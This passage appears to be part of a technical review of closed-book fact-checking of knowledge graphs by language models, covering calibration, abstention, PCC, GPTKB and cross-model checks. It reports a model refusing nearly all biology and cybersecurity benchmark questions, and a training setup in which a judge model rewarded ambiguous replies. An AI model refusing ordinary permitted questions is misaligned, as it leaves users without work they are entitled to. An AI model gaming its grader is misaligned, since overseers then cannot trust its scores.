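The contrast has its lowest ECE in Hindi and Thai, the two languages in which it ranks statements worst. Its Brier scores there are almost exactly 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, so its probabilities evidently stay close to 50%. Such probabilities give a low ECE when half the statements are true, but they barely help the user tell true statements from false ones. The average Brier score for P(True) is worse than 0.25.

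Tuning has a similar effect. Between the base models without the chat format and the tuned models with it, the contrast's ECE fell from 0.140 to 0.088, but its ROC-AUC also fell, from 74% to 65%. The ECE more likely fell because the scores moved closer to 50% as they lost information than because tuning improved calibration. In the MMLU tests, tuning damaged calibration.

The method is also sensitive to the base rate. Srey and colleagues varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90% while still assuming 50%, and the ECE rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4. With the right base rate, it fell as low as 0.04. People checking a knowledge graph are often trying to find out the base rate, so they would have to label a sample first. The ECE can also be low when the evidence is weak, because the corrected probabilities then mostly match the base rate.

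Training can partly fix the weakness in Hindi. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 4B, a small 2026 model, to give Hindi statements the same evidence as their English translations, without telling it which statements were true. Its ROC-AUC in Hindi rose from 57.0% to 70.5%, still far below its 87.9% in English.

### Measurements on triples

The closest measurement on knowledge-graph facts comes from *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, January 2026), which tested 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters on 7,731 facts from Wikidata. Each test item had a subject, a relation and a list of candidate objects. A program turned each candidate into a sentence, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", computed the sentence's probability under the model, and rescaled the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1. The candidate with the highest rescaled probability was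 the model's answer, and that probability was its confidence.

Most models were overconfident, so Kissling and colleagues tried other ways to compute confidence. One was the margin between the top two candidates. Another averaged the confidence over five wordings of the same fact, counting zero for each wording that led to a different answer. The last three columns give the calibration error, calculated like ECE but with the same number of answers in each group.

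| Model | Accuracy | Top share | Margin | Average over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 51% | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54% | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 |

Averaging over wordings worked best for most of the models. It takes five times as many queries, but that is still little compute for a closed-book check. The smallest models were far too confident when there were few wrong options, and their calibration improved as the list of candidates grew.

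The list of options always contains the right answer, so this is not a true-or-false check. Kissling and colleagues say their error values probably won't transfer to settings without fixed options.

A checker could create its own options. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) has the model invent rival claims, then scales its stated confidence in the original claim according to its confidence in the rivals. If the model is 90% sure of each of three different birthplaces, the first one no longer looks certain. The method suits relations with a single right object better than relations such as "laureate of", because several people can share a Nobel Prize in Physics. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) collects facts with several correct answers from Wikidata, listing every valid object for each subject.

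Other studies each lack one part of the direct test. Mahaut and colleagues used true and altered triples but measured how well the scores separated them, not calibration. *BLADE* (2026) tested calibration on five knowledge graphs and found that, in groups of similar confidence, its scores were never more than about five points off. But those scores come from a program trained to complete the graphs, with help from a language model, so they are not a chat model's verdicts from memory.

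Single claims from biographies are close to triples in form. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports the ECE of stated confidence in such claims for five models from 2024 and 2025. It ranged from 0.09 for GPT-4o to 0.23 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.28 to 0.48 for whole sentences. Breaking text into small facts therefore seems to help, but the Brier scores for single claims were still between 0.20 and 0.24, not much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

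Until someone runs the direct test, the safest course is to have people label a sample of facts from the graph being checked and measure the share of true facts at each confidence level. The sample has to come from the same graph because the base rate and the difficulty of the facts affect the result.

The benefit of better confidence scores depends on how many errors the current scores already find. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied graphs that language models had extracted from documents, with a checker that could read the source. They point out that if every fact in the reviewers' queue is wrong, a better ranking can't improve the queue. At least 47% of the facts they could check were wrong, so filling a queue with errors was fairly easy. A graph that is 90% true leaves much more room for improvement. In the earlier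 example of 1,000 facts, reviewers who looked at 100 of the rejected facts at random would find about 33 errors, while a perfect ranking would lead them to all 100 errors.

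## Declining to judge: PCC and selective fact-checking

A checker can abstain instead of calling a fact true or false, which leaves the fact for a search or a person to settle. Abstention reduces errors only if the checker abstains on the facts it would have got wrong, and published results often don't show whether it does.

### Four kinds of missing verdict

A model may reply that it doesn't know, in which case a search can help. It may refuse because the topic falls under a safety rule, but another model may answer. Its reply may be in a form that the program can't read, which asking again may fix. Or it may give a verdict with so little confidence that the user discards it. How often this happens depends on where the user sets the cut-off.

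Some tests score every reply without a clear verdict as "false". Suppose a model checks 1,000 facts, 900 of them true, and gives a clear verdict on 800. Among those 800, it rejects 30 true facts and 70 false ones. The other 200 facts produce 80 replies of "I don't know", 40 refusals, 30 unreadable replies and 50 low-confidence verdicts, and 90% of the facts in each group are true. Each row of the table counts one more of these groups as "false".

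| Counted as "false" | True facts rejected | False facts rejected | Share of rejections that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear "false" verdicts only | 30 | 70 | 70% |
| Also "I don't know" | 102 | 78 | 43% |
| Also refusals | 138 | 82 | 37% |
| Also unreadable replies | 165 | 85 | 34% |
| Also low-confidence verdicts | 210 | 90 | 30% |

The model now seems to catch 90% of the false facts instead of 70%, although it hasn't identified any more errors. Its rejections are also now much less useful to a reviewer.

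Refusals alone can substantially change a model's score. The testing company Vals AI tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, on graduate-level science questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% when an older Claude model answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI also found that it refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A checker that refuses so many biology questions could leave most of a biomedical graph unjudged for reasons unrelated to what the checker knows.

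How a program recognises an abstention also matters. *KARL* (2026), a method for training models to abstain when they lack knowledge, searches each reply for phrases such as "I don't know" and sends only the remaining replies to a judge model. When the judge model classified every reply, training encouraged ambiguous replies, because the judge could count them as correct if they contained the answer and as abstentions if they didn't.

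### Coverage and selective risk

Two numbers describe a checker that can abstain:

coverage = facts judged / all facts

selective risk = wrong verdicts / facts judged

Neither is informative alone, since a checker can reach a very low risk by judging only a handful of easy facts.

In a hypothetical example, a user has 1,000 facts to check, half about well-known subjects and half about obscure ones. The user keeps only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9.

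| Subjects | Facts | Wrong with no cut-off | Judged with cut-off | Wrong with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 500 | 19 | 450 | 9 |
| Obscure | 500 | 126 | 100 | 6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 145 | 550 | 15 |

The cut-off lowers the risk from 14.5% to 2.7%, at a coverage of 55%, but these totals don't show how much worse the results are for obscure subjects. Coverage is 90% for well-known subjects and only 20% for obscure ones, so 400 of the 450 unjudged facts are about obscure subjects. The remaining verdicts are wrong 6% of the time for obscure subjects, against 2% for well-known ones.

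The cut-off also discards 320 correct verdicts. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) calls such cases unnecessary abstentions. They are hard to count in practice because someone has to establish what the model knew when it declined to answer.

### How PCC decides when to search

When a language model declines to judge a claim from memory, Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency (PCC) triggers a search. Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026) built PCC at Amazon and Emory University and describe it in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*. It computes two scores for each claim.

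The first score is certainty. The program asks the model for a one-word verdict and adds up the probabilities of all tokens that mean "true", then does the same for "false":

certainty = |P(true) − P(false)|

As an exception, certainty is set at 1 if the two most probable tokens mean the same thing, such as "True" and "true". This can overstate certainty. With probabilities of 0.35 for "True", 0.33 for "true" and 0.32 for "False", the formula would give 0.36, but the exception gives 1.

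For the consistency score, the model writes several explanations on the assumption that the claim is true and several on the assumption that it is false. A separate language program estimates how strongly each pair of opposing explanations contradict each other, in both directions:

consistency = 1 − average contradiction

For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct answer will name Canberra whichever assumption it starts from, so its explanations agree. If the model is easily led, it will defend Sydney under one assumption and Canberra under the other. With three explanations on each side, the model writes six texts and the program makes eighteen comparisons, which takes more computation than a single verdict.

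PCC combines the two scores in the same way that F1 combines precision and recall:

PCC = 2 × certainty × consistency / (certainty + consistency)

A certainty of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.3 give a combined score of 0.45. Wang and colleagues use the combined score to measure calibration. They decide what to do with a claim by comparing its certainty and consistency with separate cut-offs.

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
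|---|---|---|
| High | High | Gives a verdict from memory |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations contradict each other most |
| Low | High | Asks the model what information is missing, then searches for it |
| Low | Low | Starts a deep search, with repeated rounds of queries and reflection |

Every route through the system ends in a true-or-false verdict, so its final coverage is 100%. Its weak point is that when the model is firmly wrong under both assumptions, the system skips the search that could have corrected the mistake.

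### What memory achieved and what search added

Wang and colleagues measured calibration without search, so these results describe the models' memory. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from 2025, and Mistral 7B. The claims came from SciFact (scientific claims written by experts), FELM (claims written by language models) and HoVER (claims that each combine several facts from Wikipedia).

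In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, PCC had a lower expected calibration error than the models' stated confidence. The average error was 0.34 for stated confidence, 0.32 for certainty, and 0.23 for both consistency and PCC. In Wang and colleagues' own figures, PCC had the lowest error in only 5 of the 15 combinations, and consistency alone beat it in 9, although they write that PCC has the lowest error in nearly all settings. Nearly all of the improvement therefore seems to come from consistency. An error of 0.23 is still large for accepting facts automatically.

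The accuracy results cover the whole system, including search. The table compares PCC with FIRE, an earlier system that uses the model's stated confidence to decide whether to search. Each cell gives F1 for true claims, then F1 for false ones.

| Claims | GPT-4o, FIRE | GPT-4o, PCC | GPT-4o mini, FIRE | GPT-4o mini, PCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 0.69 / 0.58 | 0.72 / 0.62 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.68 / 0.55 |
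| FELM | 0.77 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.76 / 0.60 |
| HoVER | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.52 / 0.76 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.45 / 0.71 |

PCC is ahead in 11 of the 12 comparisons, though many of the leads are small given the sample sizes of 187 claims (SciFact) and 190 (HoVER). The largest gains are on HoVER, whose claims are much less like single triples than the other claims are.

We don't know how much of this came from memory, because Wang and colleagues don't report how many claims the system settled without searching or how many of those verdicts were right. In one experiment they gave PCC and FIRE the same search tool, so that only the signal for starting a search differed, and PCC still scored higher. This is evidence that PCC's signal is better, but PCC could also have scored higher by sending more claims to search, which would not show that the model's memory is reliable.

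GPT-3.5 may be an example of this. On FELM, its F1 for false claims was 0.23 with FIRE and 0.66 with PCC, close to the 0.68 of the much stronger GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 had the same knowledge in both cases, so the most likely explanation is that PCC searched where FIRE had relied on the model's confidence.

The type of search also mattered. When the model was certain but inconsistent, a query aimed at the contradiction scored 2 to 12 points higher in average F1 than deep search on all three datasets. For uncertain but consistent claims, deep search did better on all three datasets according to the paper's text, but only on FELM according to its table.

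### An agent that may answer "uncertain"

*Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (Yang, 2026) tests a system that can withhold its verdict. An agent running on GPT 5.4 gathers evidence for up to eight rounds from web search, two search engines for research papers and a tool that runs code, so the check is not closed-book. It then returns "confirmed", "refuted" or "uncertain". Whether it abstains depends on the model's own assessment of the evidence, not on a formula or cut-off.

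The test had 95 claims, 57 true and 38 false. Yang also ran GPT 5.4 without tools and with ordinary web search, and required a verdict on every claim in both cases. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No verdict | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 92 | 3 | 0 | 100% | 3.2% |
| Web search | 93 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 2.1% |
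| Agent that may abstain | 87 | 2 | 6 | 93.7% | 2.2% |

The agent withheld six verdicts but still made two errors, as many as ordinary web search and only one fewer than memory alone. Memory alone must therefore have been right about at least three of those six claims, and web search about at least four. Yang describes the abstentions as cautious behaviour when the evidence is weak, and five of the six did rest on web pages rather than papers or code. But most of the claims the agent judged also rested on web pages, and the test was too easy for GPT 5.4 to show whether the caution prevented mistakes.

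The agent's accuracy depends on how we score its six abstentions, three of which were on true claims and three on false ones. It is 97.8% if we leave them out, 91.6% if we count them as errors and 94.7% if we count them as verdicts of "false".

The agent's confidence was less well calibrated than that of either simpler method, although the paper's title includes the word "calibrated". Yang acknowledges this for the comparison with web search. The memory-only check had a calibration error of 0.022, compared with 0.051 for the agent. However, Yang's calculation treats an "uncertain" verdict as wrong, which puts the agent at a disadvantage.

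### GPT 5.4 Nano declines to answer but not to judge

A model may decline to answer when asked for a fact but still judge whether a proposed fact is true, as GPT 5.4 Nano did in the EPFL tests. It refused most questions about the sparsely covered lottery numbers and some about basketball scores and share prices. Davidson and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it to refuse, and they consider refusal desirable in a model that recalled none of the figures.

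Nano never refused to judge a proposed figure, although its verdicts were less accurate than guessing. Suppose it checked a graph in which 90% of the triples are true. If it accepted triples at the same rates as it did at the low reasoning setting, only 86% of the accepted triples would be true.

The question format probably explains part of the difference, because a model can answer "I don't know" to a recall question, whereas the verification questions called for true or false. Training may also have taught the model to refuse a certain kind of question without teaching it to recognise the same gap in its knowledge when it is given an answer to check. A test that offered "I don't know" as an option in both formats could separate these explanations.

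This isn't limited to Nano. None of the six OpenAI and Google models refused a verification question, although Davidson and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals to recall figures closely followed its ability to recall them. Gemini 3 Flash and Flash Lite never refused recall questions either.

One possible precaution is to ask the model for the object of a triple before asking for a verdict, and to distrust the verdict if the model declines to give one. This would have flagged most of Nano's lottery verdicts. With a stronger model, it would also discard good verdicts, because such models can often verify facts they can't recall.

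### Benchmarks that score abstention

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a current closed-book benchmark that scores wrong answers and abstentions separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks factual questions about business, law, health, science, software and the humanities. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining costs nothing. The hallucination rate looks only at questions the model did not get right:

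hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The table compares two leading models as of early November 2026. Artificial Analysis reports the net scores, Gemini's hallucination rate and Claude's share of right answers. The other figures follow from these and the definitions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
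| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, but Gemini 4 Carbon was far better at abstaining. If we treat partly right answers as abstentions, Gemini's coverage was about 63% with a selective risk of 7%, and Claude's was 90% with a risk of 24%. Gemini is the better choice whenever the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one, which is surely the case for a database that other programs rely on.

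OpenAI's models from later that month are closer to Claude in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra also had the second-highest share of right answers, behind Claude Fable 5.2. So even among the strongest models of late 2026, those that answer more questions correctly are not more likely to decline the ones they would get wrong.

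Models have still improved quickly on the net score. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. The current version is harder because Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that most models could answer.

A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model knows much, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the earlier version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The benchmark also tests only how models answer questions, not how they judge proposed facts, and GPT 5.4 Nano's behaviour suggests that a model may not be equally cautious in both.

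Other benchmarks from 2026 treat abstention differently. *HalluScore* (2026) counts "I don't know" as an error but not as a hallucination, and treats a hedged wrong answer the same way. *KGHaluBench* (2026) excludes abstentions from one of its two hallucination rates. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests little-covered facts, counts both missing and wrong answers as failed recall.

These choices make headline figures hard to compare. Gemini 4 Carbon's wrong answers make up about 5% of all questions, 7% of those it answered and 11% of those it didn't get right. If every abstention also counted as a failure, its failure rate would be 41%.

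## GPTKB and other knowledge bases written by models

Researchers made many of the false facts in the tests above by altering true ones. In GPTKB, a language model wrote every triple, so the errors are the model's own. Its builders have used evidence from the web to estimate the share of true triples in three versions. Nobody seems to have published a closed-book check of GPTKB, either by the model that wrote it or by another model.

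Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, started the first version of GPTKB with one entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. They asked GPT-4o mini for facts about him as triples. Some of the objects in those triples, such as MIT, were also entities, so they used a program to prompt the model for facts about each of them, then about the entities in those answers, and so on to a depth of ten layers. Bush led to Alan Turing in two steps and to Kyoto in three. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) calls this knowledge crawling, and it resembles how a search engine follows links from page to page.

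GPT-4o mini abstained to some extent, returning no facts for about half of the 5.8 million entities in that run. But it also invented fictional characters, such as "Officer K.I.T.T. XV" and "Officer K.I.T.T. XVI".

The first two versions identified entities by name, which merged the city of Munich with the film *Munich*. Version 2.0, from August 2026, gives each entity an identifier and a one-sentence description. When a name comes up again, a model checks whether it refers to one of the similar entries. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* reports that the Eurozone, which had 21 member countries, has 30 members in GPTKB 2.0 but would have 365 if entities were identified by name alone.

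### Why the accuracy figures are hard to compare

| | Original (2024) | Version 1.5 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Triples | 101 million | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities | 2.9 million | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Cost of model use | $3,500 | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| True, according to a model with web access | 31% | 75.5% | 92.8% |
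| Plausible | 61% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Implausible or false | 8% | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| True, according to people | not measured | 75% of 100 | 94.5% of 200 |

To check the original GPTKB, a program searched the web for the subject and object of each sampled triple and gave the top five snippets to Llama 3.1 70B, which decided whether they supported the triple. Hu and colleagues write that Llama "does not independently judge truth from its parameters", so the check tests triples against documents. Llama's own knowledge may still have influenced its decisions, because when the snippets don't mention a fact, a model has little besides its own knowledge for judging whether the fact is plausible.

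Some of the improvement since 2024 is probably real. On graphs of about 20,000 entities, the web check confirmed 38% of the triples from GPT-4o mini and 78% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 also appears in the table to have made more than twice as many outright errors as the much weaker GPT-4o mini, but this is more likely because the judge put most of the uncertain triples in the original under "plausible" and sorted them differently in version 1.5.

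The judge of version 2.0 had the advantages of writing its own search queries and being given a description of each subject. In their paper on the GPTKB 2.0 website, Hu and colleagues report that without the description, the share of true triples fell from 92.8% to 80.0%, and the share of false ones rose from 0.5% to 7.7%. Across the whole graph, that is an increase from about 190,000 false triples to about 3 million.

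It is unclear which figure is better. A triple about "John Martin" is hard to check without knowing which John Martin it concerns, so the description may simply prevent misunderstandings. But a model also wrote the description, and a judge that relies on it may accept a mistake. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* acknowledges this risk.

The 94.5% figure from human judging has similar problems. One of the paper's authors judged all 200 triples, apparently with the descriptions. A second author judged 100 of them and called 90% true. In an earlier test to choose a model, the team judged triples by hand without descriptions and found that 83.5% of those from GPT-5.1 were true.

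In the run closest to the method used for version 1.5, Llama 4 Scout judged triples from version 2.0 using fixed search queries. It judged 79.9% of them true, compared with 75.5% for the Llama judge of version 1.5. By this measure, version 2.0 is about four points better, not seventeen. But the two judges were different Llama models, and fixed queries probably understate the accuracy of both versions.

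The uncertainty matters to anyone who wants to filter GPTKB 2.0. The checker from the earlier example accepts 80% of true facts and rejects 88% of false ones. If 94.5% of the triples are true and the rest are false, only about 20% of the triples it rejects would actually be false, compared with about 52% if 80% are true.

### Asking the same model again

If GPT-5.1 checked each triple in GPTKB 2.0 from memory, its agreement would be weak evidence that a triple is true, because the errors in GPTKB 2.0 came from the same weights. Models also tend to be overconfident in answers presented as their own.

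In 2024, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for facts about Vannevar Bush 100 times, and it often repeated itself. The largest group of similar runs, 52 in all, produced 1,116 triples but only 79 distinct ones, so each appeared in 14 runs on average. Yet GPTKB gives the wrong number of children for Bush, so a fact that a model keeps repeating may still be wrong.

Asking the model about a triple in reverse doesn't necessarily help to verify it. A graph that lists A as married to B should also list B as married to A, but GPTKB 1.5 often has only one of the two. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 for the missing direction in 100 marriages. It named the right spouse 9% of the time, gave no answer 13% of the time and named someone else the rest of the time. A checker that required both directions to match would reject nearly all of these triples, including true ones.

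A second model can make the same mistake as the first. *GPTKB v1.5* includes a page that compares the output of different models, where both GPT and Llama give the wrong birth date for the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever.

### OMNIA: a verdict with and without related triples

Some projects ask models to judge whether machine-proposed triples are true. Ieng and colleagues designed OMNIA to fill gaps in a graph, using Mistral 7B, a 2023 model, as the judge. To test it, they removed a fifth of the triples from each of four graphs and had OMNIA propose new ones. Mistral 7B then judged 500 proposals per graph, half of them true.

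Mistral judged each proposal in three tests. In the zero-shot test, the prompt contained only the proposal. Another test added a few triples that shared the proposal's subject, relation or object. The last instead added the triples most similar in meaning, usually two. Each cell gives F1 for proposals written as sentences, then for those written as bare triples.

| Graph | Proposal only | With related triples | With most similar triples |
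|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| CoDEx-M | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.69 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.84 |
| WN18RR | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.87 |
| Socio-economic | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.58 |

Half of the proposals were true, so a program that accepted all of them would have an F1 of 0.67. Working from memory, Mistral clearly beat that score in only two of eight cases. Giving it the most similar triples helped a lot on the first three graphs, but those triples came from the graph, so the gain is not evidence about Mistral's memory.

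The most similar triples helped much less on the socio-economic graph, the only one of the four that a language model wrote. That graph is also private, so Mistral could not have learned it in training, and sparse, so it offers fewer useful neighbours. Ieng and colleagues don't test these explanations separately.

Some of Mistral's apparent mistakes may have been true facts that the graph never contained, because a proposal seems to have counted as false if it wasn't among the removed triples.

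The experiment also measured how often rewriting triples as sentences changes their meaning. With a simple instruction, the model changed the meaning of 38 of 500 triples, sometimes turning a false triple into a seemingly valid sentence. When the instruction explicitly said to leave false statements unchanged, this didn't happen in that sample. Even when a sentence keeps the triple's meaning, the rewording can change whether a model accepts the claim. For example, Mistral rejected a WordNet triple that placed the pistachio genus in the plant family Theophrastaceae, then accepted the same claim as a sentence.

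### A neuroscience graph that two models had to approve

Stephen and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience*, used one model to extract triples from a textbook and two others, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Nemo-12B, to filter them. Each filter model had to write out its reasoning and answer "Yes" or "No", and a triple was kept only if both answers were "Yes". Of 8,000 triples, 6,157 passed.

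It is unclear how much these verdicts relied on the models' memory. The models judged whether each triple was accurate "in the context of the textbook", but the paper doesn't include the prompt or say whether the prompt contained the passage. If it did, the models were checking the triples against that text rather than against their own knowledge.

Memory probably played a larger part in the next step. Stephen and Jha used GraphMERT to predict relations that the textbook didn't state explicitly, then passed those predictions through the same two models. No single passage could confirm or rule out such a triple, so the models had to rely on inference or memory. About two thirds of the final graph's 19,755 triples came from this step.

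Stephen and Jha report no audit of the triples that passed, so the number of remaining errors is unknown. They call the 1,843 rejected triples faulty, but they don't report checking those either. A model trained on questions from the graph later outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 89.5% to 84.8%. This is weak evidence of the graph's accuracy, because the test questions came from the same graph. A false triple that passed the filter could have put the same error in the answer key.

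The value of a second approval depends on whether the two models make different mistakes. In the earlier example, one checker let 12 of 100 false facts through. If a second checker had the same error rate but made independent mistakes, only one or two of those 12 would pass both, whereas all 12 would pass if it made exactly the same mistakes. In the EPFL tests, GPT and Gemini shared more errors than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

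Using models from different companies, as Stephen and Jha did, is sensible. Kim and colleagues found that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. When two related Llama models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97% of the time. But adding more models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

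### When an answer surprises a second model

A second model can provide useful information without giving a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had it read a question together with the first model's answer, then measured how improbable it found the answer. In their example, Llama 3 8B says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5 7B assigns a low probability to "1942", which suggests an error. (The right year is 1941.)

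The measure is called cross-model perplexity. For an answer of T tokens, it is

surprise = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p)

where p is the probability that the second model gives to each token, based on the question and the earlier tokens. If a two-token answer has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the surprise is 10. If both are 0.9, it is 1.1. Gorbett and Jana also measured the second model's general uncertainty at each token, which doesn't depend on the token the first model chose.

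The method can catch the first model's confident errors. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, surprise had an average ROC-AUC of 73%, compared with 60% for the first model's own uncertainty. In one pair of models, average surprise was 154 times as high when only the first model was wrong as when both were right.

The next table covers pairs in which the second model beat the first by more than five percentage points in accuracy. All the models had at most 8 billion parameters. The trivia questions came without a passage, so they are the closest match to a closed-book check.

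| Signal | MMLU | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Second model's surprise | 75% | 76% |
| Second model's uncertainty | 63% | 74% |
| Second model asked whether the answer is right | 52% | 53% |
| Second model answers too, and a program compares | 76% | 79% |
| First model answers ten times, and a program compares | 61% | 80% |

Asking the second model whether the answer was right worked barely better than guessing. The bare prompt may partly explain this, since Llama 3.1 8B did much better in the INTRA study, where it was given ten worked examples and could write a short explanation. Still, for small models like these, it may be better to ask the second model for the object of a triple and compare its answer with the original. That would cause false alarms for relations with several correct objects.

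Surprise was also no better than the first model's own uncertainty on these trivia questions, averaging 75% over all pairs compared with 78% for uncertainty. Small models apparently tend to be unsure when they get trivia wrong, so a second model adds less on trivia than on MMLU.

The method fails when the second model has the same gaps as the first. When Mistral 7B answered trivia questions and Qwen2.5 7B, which was almost equally accurate, checked them, surprise scored 42%, worse than guessing. Trivia pairs with a large difference in accuracy averaged 78%, compared with 59% for pairs with a small difference. On MMLU, models of similar ability could check each other well if they came from different families. For obscure facts, though, the checker probably needs more knowledge than the model that wrote them. Gorbett and Jana did not test checkers weaker than the generator.

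Unusual wording causes false alarms too, as it does when a single model scores a sentence by its probability.

### Do swapped objects resemble real mistakes?

Many tests of closed-book checking use false triples made by swapping an object. If models make other kinds of mistakes, a checker that does well on such a test could still perform poorly on GPTKB.

Ghosh and colleagues examined triples from GPTKB version 1.5 by hand until they had 50 that they couldn't verify. Of these, 32 had the wrong object and nine had an ambiguous, obscure or non-existent subject. The other nine had a dubious relation, probably because the program had merged relations with different meanings. For example, one gives the film database number of a television series as its "method".

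About two thirds of the errors therefore have the same form as a swapped triple, but the wrong object is usually related to the right one, which would rarely happen with a random swap. For example, version 1.5 lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. McKinley represented Ohio in Congress, but for the 17th district.

Swapping objects can't produce the remaining third, or some of the errors in version 2.0. One triple has a railway station as its object instead of a distance. In another case, the program linked a true statement about the Linux component GSettings to the entry for dconf, a different component. A checker given only the original names would accept the statement and miss the wrong link.

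Ghosh and colleagues found no clear decline in accuracy from the first layers of GPTKB 1.5 to the last, although the later entities were less likely to appear in Wikidata. Real errors may therefore be less concentrated among obscure subjects than expected. If they are, a checker that mainly detects unfamiliar names would miss many of them.

False triples made by random swaps are too easy to reject. *KBGAN* (2017) points out that a false triple placing New Orleans in Florida is more useful, because rejecting it takes some knowledge of geography. *CoDEx* (2020) found that the best programs of the time could reject random swaps almost trivially, so it built false triples from likely objects that programs had predicted and people had confirmed were wrong.

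The hand check is necessary because the more plausible a triple that is meant to be false, the more likely it is to be true. *HaSa* (2023) showed this by hiding 30% of the triples in two graphs and generating supposedly false ones from the rest. The method designed to produce difficult cases generated far more triples that were among the hidden true ones.

It is still uncertain whether success on artificial errors carries over to real ones. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of tests for detecting false model output, warns that it may not. The results from Marchesin and colleagues are consistent with this warning, since their models caught a smaller share of real errors than of artificial ones.

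*HalluPeer* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It describes training Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, to find errors inserted into peer reviews of scientific papers. When tested on 1,161 real reviews with 20 genuine errors, the model found all 20. Its false alarm rate was 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms if each error was in a different review. The errors were reviewers' mistakes, not false triples from a model's memory, so the result may not apply to GPTKB.

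A direct test would take false triples from GPTKB, pair each with a swapped version that has the same subject and relation, and give both to the same checker. No published study seems to have done this.
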